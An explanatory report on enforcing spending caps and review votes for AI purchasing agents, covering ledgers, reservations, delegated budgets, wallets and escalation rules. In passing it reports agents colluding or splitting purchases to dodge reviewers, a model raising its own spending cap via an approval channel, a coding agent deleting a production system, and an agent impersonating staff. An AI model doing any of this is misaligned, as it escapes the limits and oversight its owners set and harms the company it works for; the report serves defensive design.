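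The incident doesn't show how often reviewers would collude. Nobody had asked these agents to review one another, and about 95% of them ran on the same research model, so they might have behaved alike without any contact. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they warn that these search agents were often unreliable. Still, a company shouldn't assume that more agents will mean more restraint. It should keep reviewers from contacting one another before the first ballot and give each a private way to alert a person, although there is no evidence from the incident that they would use it.

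### One party with several votes

A party that controls several voters can distort a vote without colluding with anyone. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. If the buying agent can start new agents and the system counts their votes, the buying agent can create three reviewers and approve its own purchase.

Duplicates can distort a discussion as well as a vote count. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeating the same answer text six times changed models' answers 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% when six distinct speakers gave it. One agent that repeats itself could therefore have as much influence as a real majority. Software can remove repeated messages before the reviewers read them, but duplicates would be harder to detect if they were reworded.

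Signing votes doesn't by itself stop one agent from voting several times. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proved only that a message came from the same key holder as earlier messages, and nothing prevented one agent from creating five keys.

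The remedy for duplicate voters is a fixed list. The company names the five reviewers in advance, issues each a credential and counts at most one vote per credential. Neither the buying agent nor the reviewers can change the list. None of these experiments tested such a list with AI reviewers, but ordinary software enforces it, so it works regardless of how the reviewers behave. Multi-signature wallets rely on the same rule.

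The list should also record who controls each reviewer. If one supplier runs three of the five reviewers and can rewrite their instructions, it can approve any purchase under a three-of-five rule, even though each has its own name and credentials. The company should either give that supplier a single vote or put two of its reviewers under separate control.

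## How does a spending cap stop a payment?

To enforce a spending cap, software outside the agent adds each proposed payment to what the agent has already spent or committed, and blocks it if the total would exceed the limit. The cap fails if the software doesn't count payments still in progress, or if the agent can pay by another route or raise the limit itself.

### From request to settled payment

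Suppose the company caps the buying agent's spending at $20,000 a month. The agent has spent $12,000 so far, and payments worth another $3,000 are in progress, so $5,000 is left. When the agent proposes the $4,000 purchase, the software works through six steps:

1. Identify the agent, so that the payment counts against the right budget.
2. Test the payee and the amount. The supplier must be on the approved list, and the price must be within the limit for a single payment.
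3. Add the new payment to past spending and payments in progress. The total is $12,000 + $3,000 + $4,000 = $19,000, which is within the cap.
4. Reserve the $4,000, which leaves $1,000 for other purchases.
5. Pay the supplier.
6. Settle or release the reservation. If the payment goes through, the $4,000 becomes spending. If it definitely fails, the money returns to the budget.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version of this procedure designed by their company, ChainIT. An agent identifies itself with a cryptographic key that belongs to its registered software. They acknowledge that the key can't show whether malicious code is running inside that software. Registering new agents must also not increase the total amount available to spend. If the buying agent could register three more agents, each with its own $20,000, it could get round the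 cap much as duplicate reviewers get round a vote.

In the second step, the software should take the payee and amount from the payment instruction, not from the agent's description of it. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a control system that does this for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The system sends any transaction it can't read to the owner for review. It makes eight checks in a fixed order: the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the budget. Only the budget check reserves money, so putting it last avoids tying up money for a payment that would fail another check.

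A payment's details must not change between the check and the payment. ChainIT's software therefore computes a digest, a short code that changes if the payee, amount or any other important detail does. The reservation and any human approval refer to this digest, and the payment component computes it again from the instruction it is about to send. If someone has replaced the supplier's bank account since the check, the digests don't match and the payment needs a new check. As in Goujon's design, the permission to pay expires quickly and works only once.

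The last step is the easiest to get wrong, because it isn't always clear whether a payment went through. Suppose the software sends the $4,000 and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the software treats the payment as failed, returns the money to the budget and tries again, the supplier may receive $8,000. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to look up the original payment by its unique reference before sending anything new. The $4,000 should stay reserved until it is clear whether the original payment went through.

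AESP is even more cautious. It counts money as spent once it has signed a transaction and given it to the agent, even if the payment then seems to fail, because the agent could still send the transaction later.

### Caps per payment, per period and in total

A cap per payment limits the damage from a single mistake, such as an extra zero in the price, but an agent with a $5,000 cap could still make ten purchases of $4,000. A cap per period limits how fast the agent can spend, and a total cap limits how much it can ever spend. Companies usually need more than one of these caps. In the main example in *Provable Authority*, an agent may pay only approved suppliers of cloud services, up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

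The simplest total cap is the money in the agent's account, if the account has no credit. Fireblocks, which sells systems for holding and moving digital assets, advises companies to give each agent only a small working balance and top it up on a schedule. Topping up turns the total cap into a cap per period. An agent with a $5,000 balance could spend all of it just before a top-up and another $5,000 just after, so Fireblocks recommends combining the balance with an hourly or daily limit.

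Daily limits have the same problem if the count restarts at midnight. Suppose an agent with a cap of $200 per calendar day spends $200 at 11:58 p.m. on Monday and another $200 at 12:02 a.m. on Tuesday. Each payment is within that day's cap, but the agent has spent $400 in four minutes.

A rolling window prevents this by counting payments from the previous 24 hours instead of the current date. At 12:02 a.m. on Tuesday, the software still counts Monday's $200, so it refuses the second payment. The agent can't spend again until 11:58 p.m. on Tuesday. The software has to store the time of each payment rather than a single daily total, which is a minor drawback. It should also count every payment still in progress, however long ago it began, because that money could still leave.

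AESP's daily and weekly limits cover rolling windows of 24 hours and seven days, but its monthly limit resets with each calendar month. A $5,000 monthly limit alone would therefore let an agent spend $10,000 within minutes, half just before the month ends and half just after. If the company also sets a seven-day limit of $2,000, the agent can spend no more than $2,000 in those minutes.

A rolling window still allows the agent to spend the whole $200 at once. Wang warns that if payments are allowed only during certain hours, an attacker could queue payments and use the entire daily budget within seconds of opening time. An hourly limit would slow the spending.

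AESP keeps a separate limit for each type of asset and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with limits of $5,000 and €5,000 can spend both. It doesn't automatically approve payments in an asset for which the owner has set no limit, a sensible default because the agent could otherwise escape the cap by switching currency.

### Two payments at once

*Provable Authority* includes a case almost identical to the running example. Two proposals for $4,000 each arrive together when $5,000 is left in the month's budget. Each is within the $5,000 limit per payment, and the budget can cover either one but not both.

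If the software only checks the balance, it can approve two payments that together exceed it, because the second check may happen before the first payment has reduced the balance.

| | Check only | Check and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Balance $5,000, approved | Balance $5,000, approved, $4,000 reserved |
| Second proposal | Balance $5,000, approved | Balance $1,000, refused |
| Total paid | $8,000 | $4,000 |
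| True balance afterwards | −$3,000 | $1,000 |

The mistake may not even show in the records. If the software calculates $5,000 − $4,000 for each payment and saves the result, it saves $1,000 both times. The budget then appears to have $1,000 left when it is overspent by $3,000.

Reserving the money solves this only if the check and the reservation are a single, uninterruptible step. Otherwise, both proposals can pass the check before money is reserved for either. AESP processes no other request between the check and the reservation, and ChainIT's ledger likewise puts competing requests in order, so that one succeeds and the other fails for lack of funds. The order determines which purchase goes ahead, which may be the less useful one.

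The case in *Provable Authority* is an illustration rather than an experiment, and the paper was written by executives of the company that designed the system. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on their product, and the earlier experiments with a thousand agents suggest the same conclusion.

A company also has to decide when to reserve the money. Reserving it before the five reviewers vote keeps it available until they finish. ChainIT's design does this for payments that need human approval, then checks the rules again before paying in case they have changed. However, an agent could tie up the whole budget with proposals that never go ahead, so reservations need to expire. The software must not let a reservation expire once it may have sent the payment.

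All payments must also go through the same ledger. If the buying agent has a company card and a cryptocurrency wallet, each with its own $5,000 limit, it can spend $10,000 without breaking either limit, because neither system has access to the other's payment records.

### Budgets passed to other agents

An agent that delegates work may need to pass on part of its budget. Suppose the buying agent has $5,000 left and asks one sub-agent to buy cables and another to book an installer. If it gives each a $5,000 limit and keeps its own, the three agents can spend $15,000 in total.

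The simplest remedy is to reduce the parent's budget by whatever a sub-agent receives. If the cable buyer gets $2,000, the parent keeps $3,000. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that splits budgets this way for dollars, model usage and calls to outside tools. If a parent has a limit on any of these, its sub-agents must have one too.

Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative budget. If a parent agent with $5,000 gave a sub-agent −$1,000, the parent would have $5,000 − (−$1,000) = $6,000. The same version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi corrected both errors in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. A company should test a spending cap with invalid values, such as negative amounts, as well as ordinary ones.

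AESP also takes a sub-agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and counts everything the sub-agent spends as spending by the parent. An agent and all the agents below it therefore can't spend more in total than the first agent's limits allow. Delegation can go at most five levels deep. The owner must sign the permissions of every new sub-agent, which prevents an agent from creating sub-agents with fresh budgets. If a sub-agent's payment needs approval, the request goes to the owner, because a parent agent can't approve it.

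*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings on what an agent can do, including the number of irreversible actions and the cost of computing, but none on purchases. Each time an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the ceilings can stay the same or fall, but not rise. The sub-agent also inherits what its parent has already used. If this rule were applied to purchases and the parent had spent $3,000 of a $5,000 ceiling, a sub-agent with the same ceiling could spend only $2,000. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never increases from one level of delegation to the next.

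That proof covers only a single line of delegation. If the parent starts two sub-agents side by side, each could inherit the same $3,000 of past spending and have $2,000 left. Together they could spend $4,000 when only $2,000 remains. To prevent this, the software must either divide the $2,000 between them or count their spending together.

Some systems set a spending cap but leave other software to track the total. In *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), an agent carries a signed digital token that records who authorised it, what it may do and how much it may spend. When an agent passes on a token, it can lower the ceiling but can't raise it. The token keeps no running total, and software that receives it checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't add up past spending. An agent with a $5,000 token could therefore use it for two $4,000 purchases, and the token would be valid both times. A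 parent agent could also give ten sub-agents the full $5,000 each, since no single token would exceed the parent's ceiling.

Prakash acknowledges this and assigns the counting to the system that runs the agents. The design is practical because any recipient can check a token in under a millisecond without contacting a central server, whereas a running total needs a record that all recipients share. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which used forged or expired tokens, attempts to gain wider permissions and similar tricks. None involved overspending with valid tokens, so Prakash did not test whether a budget would hold.

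### Limits on tokens and computing

The cap on purchases doesn't cover the cost of running the agent or its reviewers, so that cost needs its own limit. Language model providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text unrelated to AIP's signed tokens. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a token can also be a digital asset, so an agent may use text tokens while thinking about a purchase and spend digital assets to pay for it.

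Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a reported case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They propose a contract that limits several resources at once. One example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work, ten web searches, 300 seconds of computing and $5 in external costs. Reaching any one limit ends the contract.

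These limits are harder to enforce exactly than a limit on purchases. The software can check the machine's $4,000 price before paying, but it can't get the token count for a model's response until the model finishes. If that response exceeds the limit, the software can only block the next call. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it, an overrun of 40%.

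A company can reduce such overruns by limiting the length of each response. If 10,000 tokens remain and the next prompt contains 6,000, the software should allow a response of at most 4,000. This reserves the maximum possible usage in advance, as with a payment. Concordat similarly limits each response to the tokens that remain. It doesn't have each model's prices, though, so its dollar budget relies on the application to report costs correctly.

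Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a contract, the agents used 90% fewer tokens on average, 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The token limit probably explains little of the saving, because it was 50,000, well above the average use even without a contract. The contract also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three and showed the agents how much of their budget remained.

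Token limits can interfere with the other controls. If a reviewer runs out of tokens before voting, refusal by default counts its missing vote as a refusal, so a tight limit can block good purchases. If the buying agent runs out just after sending a payment, the payment may go through without anyone checking that it did. Ordinary software should therefore complete and record the payment, regardless of how many tokens the agent has left.

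### Wallets and signed mandates

Several companies now sell wallets with spending caps for agents, and Fireblocks describes its controls in the most detail. The agent never holds the private keys that move the money. It sends each payment request to Fireblocks, which applies the company's rules before signing. The rules can include a limit per payment, an hourly or daily limit, a list of permitted recipients, and a person's approval above a set amount. The agent software has no spending limit of its own. It can check that the account holds enough money, but Fireblocks warns that this isn't a cap, because an agent with enough money pays whatever the seller charges unless a rule forbids it.

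Fireblocks recommends a separate account for each agent, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't reach the others' money. Separate accounts don't limit the total loss, though. Ten agents with $5,000 each can lose $50,000 between them, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a wallet that lets agents hold and spend digital dollars without access to the private keys. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches agentic wallets for autonomous AI agents* reports that the keys are in protected hardware, away from the model's prompts, and that owners can set limits per session and per transaction. A session limit controls total spending only if something also limits how many sessions the agent can start. Another Coinbase product connects an agent directly to the user's account, again within limits the user controls. Wallets from Circle,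 which issues the digital dollar USDC, have daily or monthly limits and lists of permitted and forbidden addresses.

These descriptions come mostly from the companies that sell the products. A buyer should test the caps before relying on them, for example by sending two payments at once, paying just before and just after midnight, and trying a negative amount.

According to Blackburn and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate, cryptographically tied to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. For the $4,000 purchase, the seller could check that the mandate matches this order and that nobody has changed the price.

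A signature remains valid however many times someone presents it, so a mandate alone can't prevent a repeat payment. Blackburn and colleagues cite an extension to AP2 by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate usable only once, to guard against reuse when several requests arrive together. Single-use mandates still don't track total spending. If the budget has $5,000 left, two separate mandates for $4,000 would both be valid, so the company still needs a ledger that reserves money.

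### Keeping the cap out of the agent's reach

A spending limit written into an agent's instructions is not enough, because the model may not follow it. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets set in their prompts.

Sikaroudi's experiments with an airline's customer-service agent show how pressure weakens such rules. The instructions required the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. When simulated customers told the agent to stop asking and get on with it, an agent using GPT-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, and one using Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent followed the rule every time. Agents using Concordat never broke the rule, because the software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a "yes". That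 result was guaranteed, since the experiments used the same test to release the tools and to identify violations. The ordinary agents' failures are more informative, although they concern consent rather than spending.

Software outside the model must therefore enforce the cap, and the agent must have no way around it. Wang states that AESP guarantees nothing if the agent can sign payments directly. The record of past spending needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit it could reset its spending to zero. AESP stores its rules, running totals and reservations where the agent can't write to them. Wang notes that an ordinary web page's local storage doesn't provide this protection if the agent runs in the same page, because the agent could change it.

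The power to raise the cap needs at least as much protection as the cap. In AESP, an increase takes effect only if the owner confirms it with a fingerprint or face scan on their own device. Removing the whole list of permitted recipients also needs a scan, while adding one recipient needs only an ordinary confirmation. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so nobody can quietly widen an agent's authority.

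These safeguards work only if the agent can't give the approval itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes raised their own spending cap when they could access the approval channel.

A company should also look for changes that raise the cap indirectly. In AESP, an agent can have several policies, or sets of rules, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If the company adds an emergency policy with a limit of $20,000, a payment that meets that policy's other conditions can exceed the ordinary limit of $5,000. Wang accepts this as part of the design and leaves it to the owner to avoid overly broad policies.

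Sometimes a company wants to allow one large purchase without raising the cap. In ChainIT's design, people with the authority can approve such a purchase, but their approval covers only that payment. In one example, two people approve a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, and the agent's own limits stay at $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. The agent can't use the exception as a precedent for its next proposal.

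Lowering a cap should be quick, because a company may need to do it in an emergency. AESP lets the owner freeze an agent at any time, after which the software signs nothing more for it. But a freeze doesn't recall payments already signed, or cancel permissions the owner has given others to take money from the account. The owner has to cancel those permissions separately, and may be unable to recover money that has left.

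## What harm can happen within a spending cap?

Even with a perfectly enforced spending cap, every agent can waste its full limit each period until somebody notices. The cap also does not prevent harm that involves no payment, such as leaked data, and it can miss contracts whose cost falls mostly in later months.

### The worst direct loss

The most that a group of agents can lose by spending is

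cap per period × number of agents × periods before someone notices

If a company caps 20 agents at $200 a day each and nobody notices a problem for three days, it can lose $200 × 20 × 3 = $12,000. This assumes the agents waste every payment and the company recovers nothing. If the caps reset at midnight instead of using a rolling window, 72 hours can span four calendar days, and the loss can reach $16,000.

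All 20 agents could fail together if, for example, they received the same forged price list. A shared cap would reduce the loss. Suppose the agents normally spend about $800 a day in total, and the company caps that total at $1,000 a day. The table shows the worst loss over three days.

| Cap | One agent fails | All 20 agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| $200 a day for each agent | $600 | $12,000 |
| $1,000 a day shared by all | $3,000 | $3,000 |
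| Both | $600 | $3,000 |

With only a shared cap, one faulty agent can spend the whole group's money, so it makes sense to cap each agent's spending as well. Even then, five faulty agents spending $200 each would use up the day's budget and stop the other 15 agents from buying anything.

Finding a fault sooner reduces the loss as effectively as lowering the cap, without blocking any useful purchases. If the company finds the fault after one day instead of three, the worst loss for separate caps falls from $12,000 to $4,000. Setting the cap over a shorter period also limits the loss. Caps of $200 a day and $6,000 a month allow the same spending over 30 days, but in three days an agent could lose $600 under the daily cap and $6,000 under the monthly one.

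A small, steady loss can go on for much longer. An agent that wastes $20 a day stays far below its daily cap and costs the company $7,300 a year. If nobody notices the loss, only a cap on total spending limits it.

### Affordable purchases that nobody needs

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents with real money, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. According to PBS's *The barista is human*, it ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish the café served. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

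None of this exceeded the budget. Less than $5,000 was left when the PBS article appeared, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. An Andon Labs employee blamed the ordering mistakes on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Mona could not take an earlier order into account once it dropped out of that window. A tighter cap on each order would hardly have helped, because napkins are cheap. It might even have increased the waste by dividing the same goods among more deliveries. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. Software that checked each order against a stock list and recent orders would have caught more of these mistakes.

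Sometimes the company pays and gets nothing. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, an April survey of agents' payments over blockchains, that many systems treat a payment as complete once the money has moved, even if the seller never delivers. A cap counts $200 spent on a report the same way whether or not the report arrives.

### Commitments larger than the payment

A contract can commit a company to far more than the first payment. Suppose the buying agent has $5,000 left under its cap this month and signs up for ten software subscriptions, each costing $250 a month for at least 24 months. The first payments total only $2,500, but the company now owes $60,000 over two years, even if the cap blocks later payments.

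Google Cloud offers spending caps that pause usage, but customers who have committed to a fixed fee must keep paying it. Agents are starting to take on continuing obligations, as Mona did when it arranged the café's electricity and internet contracts.

The company can close most of this gap by counting the full minimum cost of a contract when the agent signs it. One of the subscriptions would then count as $6,000, and the software would block it.

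Other commitments have no obvious price. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that ten individually permitted purchases can make a company dependent on one supplier, expose sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts. For example, an agent might buy ten cheap tools from the same supplier, each of which stores some of the company's records. Leaving that supplier would then be expensive, so the supplier could raise its prices. Software can warn the company when one supplier's share of its purchases grows, but someone still has to judge whether the dependence matters. Thoughtworks gives no figures for how often these problems occur.

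### One purchase split into many

An agent can avoid a limit on single payments by splitting a purchase. Suppose the five reviewers vote only on payments above $500. The buying agent could pay for the $4,000 machine in eight payments of $500, or eight agents could pay $500 each. A shared budget would count the full $4,000, but nobody would have voted on the purchase. An agent might split an order because the software rejected the whole amount, without intending to be dishonest.

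Banks have long dealt with this kind of splitting. US rules require reports of cash transactions above $10,000 and forbid people to split them to avoid a report. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents' commerce with the same short title as the payments survey, warns that agents could break these rules.

Zhang and colleagues argue that authorisation usually checks transactions one at a time, so it can approve every step of a harmful sequence. An agent could repeat a permitted payment, divide a large one or time its payments to get around a limit. Colluding agents could also spread payments across their identities while each obeyed its own rules. The owner also gives permission in advance, and nobody later checks whether the total spending still fits what the owner wanted.

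Their claim that authorisation policies don't capture cumulative spending is too broad, because their own classification includes policies with cumulative limits. A shared running total stops agents from exceeding a budget by splitting payments, but it doesn't show that eight payments belong to one purchase, or that the company has bought the same report every day for a month.

Zhang and colleagues propose controls based on how much an agent has spent, how often it pays and whom it pays, which would also tighten the agent's permissions when its behaviour changes. A simple version could add up payments to the same supplier over a week and call the reviewers once the total passed $500. This would catch the split purchase of the machine if the payments went to one supplier, and a similar limit on the number of orders would have caught Mona's ten orders. The survey doesn't test such controls,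 and a rule based on changes in behaviour could block an agent that has a good reason to buy more than usual.

Agents can also cause harm together without splitting or collusion. Mao and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may react the same way to a false signal and move a market, even though each stays within its authority. For example, twenty agents might each spend a permitted $200 on the same scarce item and drive up its price. The survey recommends limits on the whole portfolio and on the market, because no limit on a single agent can prevent this.

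### Harm that costs nothing

Suppose the buying agent tries to get a better price on the $4,000 machine by emailing a supplier the company's confidential contracts with rival suppliers. The email costs nothing, so the agent still has its full $5,000 to spend. The company may lose much more than $5,000 when it next negotiates.

Deleting files can be just as cheap. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* discusses Kiro, a coding agent that deleted a live production system. Kiro had all the permissions of the engineer it worked for, so it could change anything the engineer could, and even a spending cap of zero would not have protected the system. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells software that isolates programs from one another, but the point about permissions holds regardless.

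Bad advice can cause harm even if the agent takes no action. The news aggregator Feedbagel summarises a report by The Verge about an agent at Meta that gave an employee inaccurate technical advice. The resulting security incident opened data to unauthorised access for two hours. Mona caused a different problem by impersonating Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, according to PYMNTS.

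A cap on purchases doesn't count income that the company gives up, so an agent that sells things can also lose money within the cap. For example, customers talked an AI shopkeeper at Anthropic into giving them discounts.

These harms need separate controls. The company can block the buying agent from reading confidential contracts or deleting files, and limit how many irreversible actions it can take. The company can't reliably convert these limits into dollars, because the damage from a leaked file depends on what the file contains.

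### What a cap would have changed in real cases

In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers and other services, then duplicated them by repeatedly reapplying its setup template. After about a day, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

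The agent's access had no spending limit. A $200 cap that reserved the cost of each server before the agent rented it would have kept the first day's loss to $200. AWS's budget controls would probably have acted too late, because they use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. When a cap relies on late data, the worst loss is roughly the cap plus whatever the agent can spend during the delay. This agent spent about $272 an hour, so a 24-hour delay would have added about $6,500 to the $200, and a ten-minute delay about $45. Google Cloud claims that the caps on its AI services take effect within minutes.

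The cap must also cover every service the agent can run up charges on. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that a limit on language model calls would not have counted the cost of the AWS servers. An alert isn't enough either. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes a Google Cloud bill of £11,550 for training a model overnight, despite a £5 budget alert. No agent was involved, but an agent could just as easily run up a bill while its owner slept.

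An agent that holds money directly can lose it even faster. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to make a small donation to a social media user but sent its entire holding of one token. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* puts them at about $250,000. The recipient sold them for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. The agent's developer said a crash had erased the agent's record of what it owned.

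The agent could send everything it held, so in effect its only cap was its balance. A limit slightly above the intended gift would have prevented the loss if it covered every token the agent held. The agent meant to send 4 SOL but sent a different cryptocurrency, so a limit on SOL alone would not have stopped the mistaken transfer.

The largest reported bill is also the hardest to verify. The Decoder's *One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month* and Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI* both repeat an Axios report about an unnamed company that had set no usage limits on its employees' licences. If the company had 10,000 employees, a monthly cap of $1,000 each would have limited the bill to $10 million. The report doesn't show that an agent malfunctioned, since the employees may have wanted much of that usage.

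### Choosing the amount

A spending cap is useful for limiting financial losses even if it doesn't check whether each purchase makes sense. The company in the first example knows in advance that it can't lose more than $12,000 in three days, whatever goes wrong with its agents. Checking the purpose of each payment would add another reviewer that could make mistakes. A cap doesn't limit the harm from leaked data or deleted files in the same way, because the amount spent doesn't reliably reflect the damage.

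A company can set each agent's daily cap by dividing the loss it can tolerate by the number of agents and the number of days before someone notices a problem. If it can tolerate a loss of $6,000 and would notice within three days, its 20 agents can each have $6,000 / (20 × 3) = $100 a day. If an agent needs $150 on a busy day, the company could check the accounts every two days, which allows $150 each, or give each agent $200 within a shared limit of $2,000 a day. Either choice keeps the worst loss at $6,000.

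A cap that is too low stops useful work and produces many requests for exceptions. Suppose that raising the cap for each of 20 agents from $100 to $200 a day, with no shared limit, spares a manager 15 requests a day, and that each request takes five minutes of time worth $60 an hour. The higher cap saves $75 a day but adds $6,000 to the worst loss over three days, so it saves money overall unless that full extra loss happens more often than about once every 80 days. This calculation leaves out the bad purchases that the manager would have refused, but people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit. A cap that is too high gives little protection. At $2,000 a day each, the same agents could lose $120,000 in three days before anyone noticed.

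Little published evidence shows how companies choose the amount of a spending cap. Mao and colleagues note that loose limits permit large unauthorised payments and strict ones hinder legitimate work, but they don't suggest figures. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found in a July survey that 95% of enterprises had at least one agent-enabled workflow in production, and it argues that cost control has fallen behind. Thoughtworks recommends fixed caps for small purchases of well-defined digital services, such as computing or data, and extra checks for new suppliers and long contracts.

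Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers cap their spending on AI models. At the limit, its software blocks further requests by default, but customers can choose to switch to another model so that engineers can keep working. Switching models is risky for reviewer agents, because the customer chose the approval threshold to suit the original model's error rates.

A company without past spending data could record its agents' spending for a few weeks under a low shared limit, then set each agent's cap slightly above what it needs on a busy day. The company should later check which purchases the caps blocked and whether they were good ones. A cap that has never blocked anything may be well chosen or far too high, so the company also needs to compare it with what the agent normally spends.

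## When should the agents stop and ask a person?

Agents should stop and ask a person when the loss a review is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. By that rule, most small purchases don't need a person, while a large payment or one to an unfamiliar supplier often does. A narrow vote in favour is a weaker reason to ask than it seems. Requests also have to be rare enough for people to read them properly.

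### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if

chance that the purchase is bad × loss if it is × chance that the person catches it > cost of the review

The chance that a purchase is bad depends on how the reviewers voted. Take the five reviewers with the shared blind spot, who all approve the same 5% of bad purchases and err independently on 5.26% of the rest. As before, 2% of proposals are bad, and each reviewer independently refuses 10% of good ones. After a unanimous approval, the steps are:

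1. Bad purchases that all five approve make up 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of proposals.
2. Good purchases that all five approve make up 0.98 × 0.9⁵ = 57.87%.
3. The chance that a unanimously approved purchase is bad is 0.1 / (0.1 + 57.87) = 0.17%.

Bad purchases approved three to two make up 0.02 × 0.95 × 10 × 0.0526³ × 0.9474² = 0.0025% of proposals, and good ones make up 0.98 × 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.14%. A purchase approved three to two therefore has about a 0.035% chance of being bad, a fifth of the chance after a unanimous vote.

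One in 580 unanimously approved purchases is bad. If a review costs $20 and catches every bad purchase, preventing one loss takes 580 reviews and costs about $11,600, so reviews are worthwhile only if the loss would be larger than that. For the $4,000 purchase, the expected loss after a unanimous vote is $6.90, which is less than the cost of a review, so the company should go ahead without asking.

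| Vote | Chance of a bad purchase, shared blind spot | Review pays above | Chance of a bad purchase, independent errors | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.17% | $11,600 | 0.00003% | $58 million |
| 4–1 | 0.0002% | $9.3 million | 0.003% | $714,000 |
| 3–2 | 0.035% | $57,500 | 0.23% | $8,840 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed errors. If each reviewer errs 10% of the time and all errors are independent, a three-to-two vote is more suspect than a unanimous one. With the other figures unchanged, the unanimous vote is more suspect if the shared blind spot covers more than about 2.8% of bad purchases. Kohli's panel was less accurate when it was divided, so a company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before deciding which votes to treat as a warning.

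Adding reviewers can make a unanimous vote even more suspect. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which a rare fault leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this fault, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. In the purchasing example, 20 approvals out of 20 would leave a 0.83% chance that the purchase is bad, because 20 honest reviewers would rarely all approve even a good purchase.

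A split vote is a better reason to ask a person when the panel has narrowly refused. With two approvals and three refusals, the purchase is still about 95% likely to be good, so a $20 review would recover an average of $379 of the $400 benefit. If errors are independent, it would still recover $338. But an approver who approves everything would also reverse correct refusals. With $400,000 at stake, that would cost the company an average of about $21,000 per narrow refusal.

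### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Limits the largest direct losses | Misses cheap but damaging actions, and agents can split purchases |
| Irreversibility | Gets a decision while the company can still stop the action | Used alone, sends many trivial payments to a person |
| Unfamiliar payee | Catches forged suppliers and changed bank accounts | Misses fraud by a known supplier |
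| Low confidence | Finds cases the agent considers difficult | Models misjudge their own accuracy |
| Split vote | Recovers good purchases that the panel narrowly refused | Misses mistakes that all the reviewers share |
| Deadlock | Keeps a useful purchase from failing by default | An attacker can cause deadlocks to flood the approver |
| Earlier actions | Catches harmful sequences and split purchases | Needs a complete record of what the agents did |

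How companies combine these triggers affects how many actions reach a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates if confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. It also lists purchases as irreversible, so the rule would send every purchase to a person, whatever its cost. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more selective gate that blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate judges each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. For a purchase, software could calculate the amount at risk by multiplying the price by the share that the company couldn't recover. If the supplier refunds 80%, the $4,000 purchase puts $800 at risk.

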